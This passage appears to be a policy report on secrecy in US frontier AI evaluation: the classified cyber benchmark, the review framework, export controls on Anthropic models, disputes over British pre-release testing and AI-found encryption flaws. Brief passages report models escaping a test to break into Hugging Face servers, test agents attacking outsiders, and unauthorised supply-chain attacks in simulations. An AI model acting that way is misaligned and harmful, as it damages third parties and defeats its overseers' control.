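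The section on testing ends with a clause stating that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. The clause does not affect powers the government already had. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to issue the directive that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. *Complaint* (2026), by Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, describes this as the first use of that authority to control access to an AI model. Later in June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new models to partners the government had vetted. A developer deciding whether to join the voluntary framework would have had both cases in mind.

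### The direction to stop publishing

A week after the order, news outlets reported that the administration had told the institute to stop publishing its findings. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relays one of these stories, which cited several people familiar with the matter. They said the instruction covered public reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. The government has not published the instruction, so its exact scope is unknown.

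The executive order does not require a halt, although it may have prompted one. If the government keeps its threshold for cyber capabilities secret, a series of public scores for American models could help outsiders estimate it. Publishing no scores would be the simplest way to prevent that. This is only a guess about the motive, and it would not explain a ban on reports about other subjects.

Budd wrote to the White House on 26 June, asking it to let the institute publish "to the extent possible". He supported the order's aims and called the NSA's expertise critical. But he argued that open findings help later researchers, and that the institute's published work on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. His letter is evidence that one could favour a large role for the NSA and still object to the halt.

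### What the institute still published

The institute published several assessments and documents on methods after the June direction, according to NIST's list of its output. The Associated Press therefore overstated the change when it reported in November that the institute "has stopped publishing its research" (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

The first was an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The institute finished the 21-page report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on 8 July and released it nine days later. The summary, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), compares the model's overall capabilities to those of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, and its cyber capabilities to those of Claude Opus 4.6. The institute found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American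 models did, and that it might resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models the institute had evaluated.

On 23 July the US and British institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model was already available, but Moonshot had not yet released its weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks that require a model to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target system, while the strongest American models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

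The institutes also used "The Last Ones", the simulated company network on which Britain had tested Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The testers turned off safeguards on the strongest American models to measure what they could do, and those models averaged 28.5 steps. The report does not name them, so readers can learn roughly how dangerous the leading American models are but not which company made the most dangerous one.

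The institute later assessed GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. It also published advice on preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training and evaluation, and a draft guide to measuring "uplift", or how much using AI improves a person's performance. The public can comment on the draft until 22 February 2027. Outside researchers can therefore still criticise the methods the institute recommends, but they cannot see how it applies them to new American models.

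NIST's list has no full assessment of a named American model more recent than the joint tests of 2024, so such reports were not being published regularly even before the June direction. By May 2026 the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, and the public had seen very few of the results. The exact number of missing reports can't be calculated from that count, because it includes tests done after release and may include several tests of the same model.

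The institute has reasonable grounds for treating the Chinese models differently. They have open weights, so anyone can test them, and the institute has no agreement with their developers that might restrict publication. But this makes the public record uneven. The US government has published its finding that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from developing attacks, while any similar finding about an unreleased American model goes privately to its developer. The published methods and the favourable findings about GLM-5.2 are some evidence that the tests are not biased. Even so, a Chinese developer asked to share confidential research with the institute would notice which countries' models it criticises in public.

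### A finished framework that few could read

The White House met its 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The White House would not disclose the framework's contents or when companies would begin to use it. The executive order classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily share material widely just because it was unclassified.

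The public knows about the framework's contents mainly from people briefed at White House meetings with companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, the framework defines a covered model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the review, officials would store the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and keep detailed logs of access. Officials from various parts of the administration would take part, so no single office would be in charge.

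These sensible precautions address some of the dangers of handing models to a government. Congressional Research Service analysts had warned in July that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models could become a target for attackers. They also warned that a major developer might decline to take part, or that the review might be too short to identify a danger, and secure storage would not solve either problem.

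The exclusion of open models leaves another gap. Under the reported definition, the framework would not cover even a very capable American model if its developer planned to release the weights. Officials can do little to restrict a model once anyone can download it, but they could still examine it before release.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit model versions as close as possible to public release. This should help testers avoid the problems they had with an early version of o1 in 2024. The same approach would suit exempt research less well, because reviewers would see little of the work that led to the model.

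### The records lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy filed a request with four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) covers the framework's complete text, the names of the participating companies, and the legal authority the government was relying on. It also covers similar records about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the administration had created under another part of the order.

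By 1 September no agency had produced a record or agreed to speed up its response, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026). Only the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had addressed the substance of the requests, and it said limited resources would prevent it from answering within 20 days. Protect Democracy sued all four agencies that day in federal court in Washington. It stressed that it was not seeking the classified benchmark or threshold.

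The first records arrived about two weeks later. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes 132 pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. The visible text showed little except that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

The two sides reached an agreement in September, but three months after the original request, Protect Democracy still did not have the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote to the group in early November and declined to produce key documents.

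That delay supports one of the arguments Protect Democracy made in its complaint. Developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months, so officials may apply the framework to several of them before a court rules on whether the public can read it. Even if Protect Democracy won completely, the ruling would come too late for the public to comment on those decisions.

### Who the institute answers to

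The institute's leadership was unstable throughout this period. Transformer reported that in April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director, a move some attributed partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST became acting director.

The institute also had little influence on the government's largest decisions about AI. It appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June directive, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. But Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little effect on the outcome and that it depended mostly on a struggle among the president's advisers.

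By October the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name follows Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence", which officials were applying across the government. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes a cable extending the change to speeches, websites and official titles. The term, as used here, includes ordinary AI systems as well as AI far beyond human ability. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute still leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks and is also responsible for guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology.

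Who controls the institute matters more than its change of name. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary had reportedly invited Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the institute. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made decisions about AI.

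In November, the Associated Press reported a looser arrangement, citing two former officials who said the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. These accounts may describe the same change at different stages, but both rely on unnamed sources and neither establishes that the institute was formally transferred.

Being closer to the president could help the institute. Some supporters of the move told the Associated Press that it might bring the institute more prominence and money, and it needs both. Its regular budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer put this year's total nearer $15 million, counting part of a government loan. Decision-makers could also hear more easily from staff whose evidence they had neglected.

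White House officials could soften or suppress findings that embarrassed a favoured company, or use a finding against a company they disliked. ABC News reported fears of the first kind, but no public evidence shows that either has happened. Outsiders would find either hard to detect, because they cannot compare the institute's findings with what officials did about them.

These changes should also worry developers. Anthropic signed its first agreement in 2024 with an institute inside a measurement agency. By late 2026, an administration it had repeatedly clashed with was reportedly bringing that institute's staff under closer political control. A developer considering confidential disclosure needs to think about who might later run the office that receives its information, especially if it is handing over a model with reduced safeguards.

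### How much secrecy the tests need

The administration has published only a partial case for secrecy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a partnership between government and industry that avoids burdensome regulation and protects American technology from foreign adversaries. TechRadar's article on the lawsuit, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*, reports that the White House considered it legitimate to withhold some aspects of the evaluation.

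The government is clearly right to keep some details of its testing private. A foreign government could learn from the tests which attacks worry American officials most, and a developer that knew a test's threshold could adjust a model to score just below it. Companies may also reveal less if a competitor can get the information through a records request. But these arguments do not apply equally to everything the government has kept private.

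| Material | Does the order classify it? | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber benchmark and threshold | Yes | Officials, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Review framework | No | Officials and invited companies |
| Criteria for choosing trusted partners | No | Not public |
| Results for new American models | No rule on publication | Officials and probably the developer |
| Assessments of Chinese open-weight models | No rule on publication | Everyone |

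The case for secrecy is weakest for the framework itself. The White House has acknowledged that the framework is unclassified and has shown it to companies. Officials could black out any parts that might help a thief, such as details of where they store the models, and release the rest. Protect Democracy argues that without seeing the rules, Congress cannot oversee the programme, courts cannot review decisions they cannot identify, and excluded companies cannot find out why they were excluded. The administration could reply that a voluntary arrangement needs less oversight than a regulation, but that reply is less convincing because the arrangement also helps to decide who gets early access to the most capable models.

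Groups from across the political spectrum share the objection. In September, more than two dozen organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the White House to release the framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy could also entrench the most powerful laboratories, because smaller and open-source developers had mostly been left out of the discussions.

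Test results are harder to publish safely, because scores alone can help an attacker. But Britain published Mythos Preview's scores without disclosing its methods, and the US institute helped to publish anonymous scores for American models in July. The administration could therefore safely publish more than it does, though it might reasonably delay a result while a developer fixes a flaw.

Protect Democracy also compared the government's silence with the response to an incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. METR and another independent group, Redwood Research, published their own analysis of about 1,300 records of the models' activity. Protect Democracy argues that researchers working on this kind of failure cannot tell whether the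 government's framework tests for it. The comparison is imperfect, because explaining a past accident is less risky than publishing a test that officials still want to use. But the government could say whether it tests for such escapes without revealing how.

Outside reviewers can catch some errors without anything being published. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no qualified outsider is there to notice mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. Cleared officials would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

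This would add time to a review that may last only 30 days, but it would be an improvement, because someone outside the NSA could challenge a faulty test without exposing it. It would do less to reassure foreign governments. The centres work under contract to the Defense Department, so a rival state would have little reason to regard them as independent.

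## Disputes over sharing unreleased models with allied governments

A developer that wants to show a model to a foreign government may need its own government's consent. The United States restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models twice in 2026, by a legal order in June and, according to anonymous officials, by a private request in September. Both restrictions affected Britain, a close ally whose institute had been testing American models before release since 2024.

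### The June order on foreign nationals

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an export control directive. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence and security research institute RUSI, quotes the directive's main instruction to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national". The directive applied both inside the United States and abroad, and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not quickly build a way to check its customers' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

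The quoted wording makes no exception for allied governments or their testers. Officials at the British institute are foreign nationals, as are most people who would work for an international body, even one based in Washington.

Keir Starmer's government, then in office, spent the following weekend asking the White House to restore British access. A source close to Donald Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of a British exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. That account comes from one unnamed person, but there is no sign that Britain ever got an exemption. Starmer was due to see Trump at the G7 summit in France that week. European leaders also met Trump and the heads of AI companies there but did not discuss the directive, according to RUSI.

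The order's legal basis was uncertain. Export specialists told Reuters it was unclear whether the Commerce Department could treat customers' remote access to the models as an export. SC Magazine UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* reports that Legion, a legal AI start-up with developers in Canada, went to court on 23 June, arguing that the restriction had unlawfully disrupted its business. These objections did not keep the models available, because Anthropic complied with the order before negotiating.

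Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after nationality checks were introduced, while Mythos 5 remained available only to approved organisations. The Next Web later wrote that the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5, so it is unclear how much a user's nationality still mattered. The British institute was running Mythos 5 by 25 July, when its test agents first attacked outsiders. Who approved the institute's access, and on what terms, is not public.

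### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic released its next models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 was for general use, while Mythos 5.1 had looser restrictions in biology and cybersecurity and went only to vetted users. The British institute could presumably use Fable 5.1 as any customer could, but it would have learned more about the underlying model's capabilities from Mythos 5.1.

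The institute did not receive Mythos 5.1 before launch. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the Financial Times's claim that nobody had previously withheld a major model from the institute in this way. That is probably too strong, given 2024 reports that three of the four major developers had not provided the early access Britain wanted. ITPro claimed only that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests.

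The institute's lack of access is well established. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged it, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic's launch announcement described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said the company was working with the US government to extend access to international partners. The Financial Times reported that comparable US organisations had access, and Anthropic's system card cites external tests by the American evaluator METR.

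The reason for leaving Britain out is less certain. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until the US government had reviewed them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) attributes Politico's story to one person familiar with the matter and one senior administration official. An unnamed British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

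That is fairly good evidence for an anonymous story, because the sources include officials from both governments, whose interests differed. But the White House did not respond to either outlet, and neither company has publicly confirmed receiving the request. The request's exact wording is unknown, including whether it set a time limit or mentioned any penalty.

The Russian newspaper Kommersant's article *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) places the White House's decision in late September and says Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5.1 after the request. But Anthropic had launched the model without British testing more than three weeks before Politico's story. Either the White House made its request earlier, or Anthropic had another reason to withhold the model from British testers, possibly related to its pause of some outside cyber evaluations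 after the summer's incidents. Anthropic's reference to coordinating with the US government makes official pressure the likelier explanation, though the company has not explained its decision.

OpenAI did share a model with Britain at about the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, lists the British institute's evaluations of the model's alignment and of how well others could monitor it. The British government pointed to this work when journalists asked about Anthropic. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also confirms that the institute tested the model before its public release, with the filters against hacking turned off.

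A senior US official told Politico that reviewing models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The tests of GPT-6 Astra fit this policy if American officials finished their own review before the British began, or if both governments tested the model before release. The tests are harder to reconcile with a general ban on sharing unreleased models. The public record does not show which government received GPT-6 Astra first.

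The dispute also did not stop the British institute from publishing findings unfavourable to OpenAI. On 28 September, four days after Politico's report, it released its results on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in simulations. A government that objects to such results may find it easier to block an ally's access to the next model than to suppress findings the ally already has.

Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treats this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The headline uses the more cautious "could withhold", and neither company had replied to Kelly's questions, so the claim about these three models remains unconfirmed.

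### The reported reversal and the position in December

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind and that developers could again give Britain early access to their models. Reuters covered the story in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), published by The Straits Times, and noted that Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. It interpreted the change as a softer American position on international AI safety work. Butcher (2026) reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that Britain was preparing to push for tougher security measures and international regulation.

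*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between Politico's story and The Telegraph's, so the figure probably measures how long the dispute was in the news. The institute had been without Mythos 5.1 since at least 1 September, 40 days before The Telegraph's report.

Later events support the report of a reversal. The institute had run both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 by 23 October, when it published its investigation of the July incident. In November, OpenAI released its next models with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on that card, has a section on misaligned behaviour that the British institute found. If OpenAI could include those findings in its own safety report, the institute had probably tested the model before launch.

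| Model | Launch in 2026 | Did the British institute test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unclear |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Unclear |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Probably |

The institute still had deep access to OpenAI's models in December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests on its hardest simulated network, which has stronger defences than "The Last Ones" and no deliberate opening for attackers. With their cyber safeguards disabled, the two models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute wrote that it expected to test other companies' models in future.

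The current situation with Anthropic is less clear. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2, which is different from giving a government tester early access. The institute started with OpenAI's models on its new network, but this may only reflect its schedule, so it is weak evidence of a continuing problem.

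Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute still has no legal power to compel companies to share models. The White House has published neither the policy it reportedly applied in September nor a commitment not to apply it again.

### The EU cybersecurity agency's wait

The European Union also had trouble getting access to Anthropic's most capable models. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, according to The Next Web. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 by then, and Bloomberg reported that ENISA still could not use it. Tests of the older model could help European organisations prepare for attacks, but they came too late to affect its launch.

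The cause of the delay is not public. The American export controls covered part of the period, but Anthropic may also have had security concerns, or the two sides may have disagreed about terms. RUSI interprets Anthropic's 2 June announcement of wider access to Mythos as partly an attempt to make amends with European organisations. The Commerce Department's directive arrived ten days later.

The EU has legal powers that Britain lacks. Under its AI Act, a separate body, the AI Office, can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, using independent experts if it wishes. However, RUSI observes that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. ENISA's experience suggests that other kinds of agencies may not get quick access either.

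### What the international network shares

Ten governments founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a forum for cooperation on AI testing, in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Belfield counted Germany and Italy as members in 2024, but the official list does not include them. China is not a member.

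In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflects the group's focus on the science of testing. The document describes members exchanging knowledge about how to evaluate AI, but does not mention exchanging unreleased models.

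The network's other activities follow the same pattern. The Australian Department of Industry reported that members met in Vancouver, under the network's old name, to work on safety science. A joint exercise in July 2025 covered AI agents that might leak sensitive information, commit fraud or create cybersecurity threats. AISI says the exercise was meant to advance methods for testing agents.

In February 2026, before a summit in India, the network published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated tests. Both AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced it, so the US institute was still taking part under an administration that often criticised international oversight of AI. Methods are much easier for the US government to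 share than models because they give foreign officials no new access to American technology.

Members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a major machine-learning conference. By then the network had finished its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026), on automated tests of language models. Under this guidance, described in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), evaluators should define what they want to learn and choose suitable tests, use settings and scoring rules that allow fair comparisons, try repeatedly to bring out a model's full ability, and keep adequate logs. The intended readers include independent testers outside government.

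Three members published their own papers. Singapore's institute examined how to test a whole AI system instead of the model alone. The French institute advised testers with limited time to decide first whose decision a test will inform and what result would change it. This is good advice for reviewers of exempt research, since a test that could not change the exemption decision would waste access that is hard to obtain.

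The Canadian paper argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about the purpose and methods of their tests, but should withhold sensitive details such as cyberattack datasets, material on chemical or biological weapons, and insights into jailbreaks. Publishing these could help criminals or spoil the tests for later use. This is a sensible rule for publication, but governments would need a different one for deciding which of the withheld details to share with one another.

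The network's published work shows that its members share methods, but there is no public evidence that they share findings on unreleased models through the network. They might do so privately. The documented cases are between individual governments, above all Britain and the United States, whose 2024 partnership included shared access to models. AISI says Britain's May 2026 agreement with Australia covers best practices and research findings, but does not mention access to models.

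Shared testing methods could make confidential findings more useful. If two institutes run the same test in the same way, one can understand the other's score without seeing the model. The recipient would still have to trust that the tester had the right version of the model and made a serious attempt to bring out its abilities. A government that suspected an ally of protecting its own companies would want to repeat the test, which would require access to the model.

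### Why Kimi K3 was easy to share

The US and British institutes had no comparable difficulty with Kimi K3, the Chinese model they assessed together in July 2026. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes published their joint results on 23 July, only a week after the model's release.

The report, which NIST updated in August, measured both the gap between Kimi K3 and the leading American models and Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. On the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 finished six steps behind Kimi K3 on average.

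Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the testers ran only selected cyber tests and based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. That made the estimate less certain than those for other models. UK AISI planned to run its usual tests for open-weight models once the weights were public. The institutes could therefore publish a quick preliminary result and then do more work without asking Moonshot for special access.

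Cooperation was easy because the model was already public, its weights were soon to be released, and neither government had to protect Moonshot's commercial interests. Both governments also wanted to know how close Chinese developers were to the leading American ones.

Even in an exercise with so few secrets, the institutes protected the American models more than the Chinese one by leaving them unnamed.

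The joint assessment also came out between the June directive and the September request. The two institutes could evidently still work together during a year of disputes over access, which suggests that the main obstacle was the US government's wish to control American models. But the Kimi K3 assessment is a poor precedent for sharing unreleased research with China, because the institutes examined a product that Moonshot had chosen to sell, and Moonshot did not have to show them anything in confidence.

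### Why Washington wants to go first

American officials told Politico that they wanted to review models before Britain did, to make sure US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. A model that can find unknown software flaws might find them in American power stations or government networks, and an early review would let officials warn the operators before more people could use the model.

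This is a good argument for a short delay before a model goes to hundreds of companies. It is weaker when the recipient is a small team of government testers, although every additional recipient adds to the risk of theft or an accident. Britain and the United States also use much of the same software, so a second skilled team might find dangerous flaws sooner. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the exclusion of the British institute a "worrying precedent" and said the institute had more overall capacity than its American counterpart.

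A delay would also do less harm if Britain still received the model before release. Executive Order 14409 allows up to 30 days for the American review, and a developer could let allies begin testing as soon as that review ended. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without waiting for Britain, so the British institute lost the chance to report a problem in time for Anthropic to fix it before release.

Other American objections have little to do with security. The official who spoke to Politico also justified the policy by saying that the developers were "American companies". Kommersant reports that Trump said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. From that point of view, a British-led network that relies on early access to American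 models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad, an objection that better security and stricter confidentiality rules would not answer.

### Why allies want access of their own

Allied governments have a practical reason not to rely on American reviews. American reviewers might reasonably give priority to dangers to the United States and pay less attention to the systems an ally depends on. People and institutions in allied countries use these models, and a British government spokesperson told ITPro that the risks "do not stop at national borders". According to The Next Web, British hospitals and financial firms had built Fable 5 into their work before it became unavailable in June. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, pointed to the use of advanced models in drones and cyber defence.

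Secrecy makes it harder for allies to trust another government's assessment of a model. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports British fears that only Washington would review frontier models, and that the White House refused to publish the framework it used. An ally that doesn't know how a model was tested or what the results were cannot judge whether to worry about it. RUSI warns that exclusion could also encourage countries to build their own models or rely more on open-weight ones. Many open-weight models are Chinese, so restricting access to protect America's lead might partly undermine that lead.

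Critics disagree about what Britain should do. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. But a British law like the one the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed could not exempt an American company from a US export control, and a developer facing conflicting demands from the two governments might not offer the model to British customers. McBride was more pessimistic, calling any British AI strategy that relies on the institute for more than two years "unserious".

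Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute can remain useful while depending less on early access. They suggest that it help build a British AI testing industry and do more research on verification, meaning ways to check claims about AI systems. They also think it could be an "honest broker", because it belongs to neither of the two leading AI powers. That would be valuable in a channel between the United States and China. But Chinese officials might doubt the neutrality of an institute with close American ties, and the institute could do little brokering if Washington again told developers to keep their models from it.

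### When the developer's own government objects

A home government can close a channel by legal order, as the Commerce Department did with the Fable 5 order in June. The dispute over Mythos 5.1 suggests that an informal request may be enough. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the September request, although no public source identifies a law that required it to. After the June order, Anthropic had good reason to take even an informal request seriously.

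RUSI argues that a shared standard for access would help companies resist such pressure. Each developer now negotiates alone with a government that can restrict its sales or offer it contracts. The government would keep this power under a common rule, but a company could defend sharing a model by pointing out that its competitors had to do the same.

For exempt research, the developer would have to promise to make the disclosures, and its home government would have to agree not to block them and to specify any exceptions in advance. Governments would find that harder to accept than sharing a model shortly before launch, because a report on unfinished research might reveal a better training method or a breach of the agreement. Those are the reports a home government would most want to keep from going abroad.

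## The cryptographic weaknesses disclosed to governments in December 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave the US government research results that could help people break encryption. Their earlier disclosures to governments had mostly concerned products, such as how capable a model was or how easily users could get past its safeguards. This time the knowledge itself was dangerous, and a thief could probably use it without the model that produced it. Of the known cases, this one comes closest to the confidential disclosure of dangerous research.

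### What the companies reported

Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at each company had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security depends on while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics of those methods, so they have existed from the start. The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public.

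In 2025, OpenAI could repair two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within a business day because it controlled the product. A mathematical weakness is much harder to fix, because everyone who relies on the affected method has to replace it. The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand a future quantum computer. NIST, which houses the US AI institute, also sets the standards for this kind of encryption. According to the companies, the new standards use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Both companies moved their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Keeping that commitment will be expensive, so it is the statement's best evidence of how seriously they take the findings.

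The US government is the only recipient named in the statement. The companies said they reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish the affected algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to prevent their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

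Anthropic had published similar research when less was at stake. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 30 November the company published work on lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), outside cryptographers found it interesting but no threat to current systems. Anthropic therefore seems to publish attacks that endanger nobody yet and withhold those that might. This rule is sensible, but outsiders cannot check how the company applies it to results they have not seen.

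### Who learned of the findings

The US government made the first public announcement on 2 December. In a joint statement with two other federal offices, the NSA said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The NSA also issued its own notice that day, which *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes at length. In the notice, the agency urged operators of the most sensitive government systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards and called the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, "a significant threat".

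The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two documents. They may be consistent, though neither explained how. The NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, so even a slow-moving danger is urgent for secrets that must be kept for decades.

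The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed to journalists that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms, and said that questions about who made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

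| Recipient | Evidence of a briefing | Date of the briefing |
|---|---|---|
| US government | The companies' joint statement | Not public |
| Britain's NCSC | Whitehouse's confirmation | By 3 December |
| Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company | A post by its chief executive | By 3 December |
| Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI | None | Unknown |

*BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie* (2026) reports that on 3 December the BSI recommended a rapid switch to the new standards. Teraz.sk's *BSI vyzval na posilnenie šifrovania údajov pre obavy z vývoja AI* (2026) links the recommendation to worries about AI and mentions a similar appeal by the NSA. The recommendation does not show that Germany was briefed privately, because the BSI could have made it after reading only the American notice. Britain is the only foreign government whose briefing is well documented.

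The public warning may have come about two months after the private report. Anonymous sources in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, said that Anthropic had paused its AI-powered cryptography research by October and that the NSA had asked for such pauses. If the findings prompted the request, officials knew of at least some of them by then. Britain could have learned of them at any point between the private report and the public warning.

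### The terms of the disclosure

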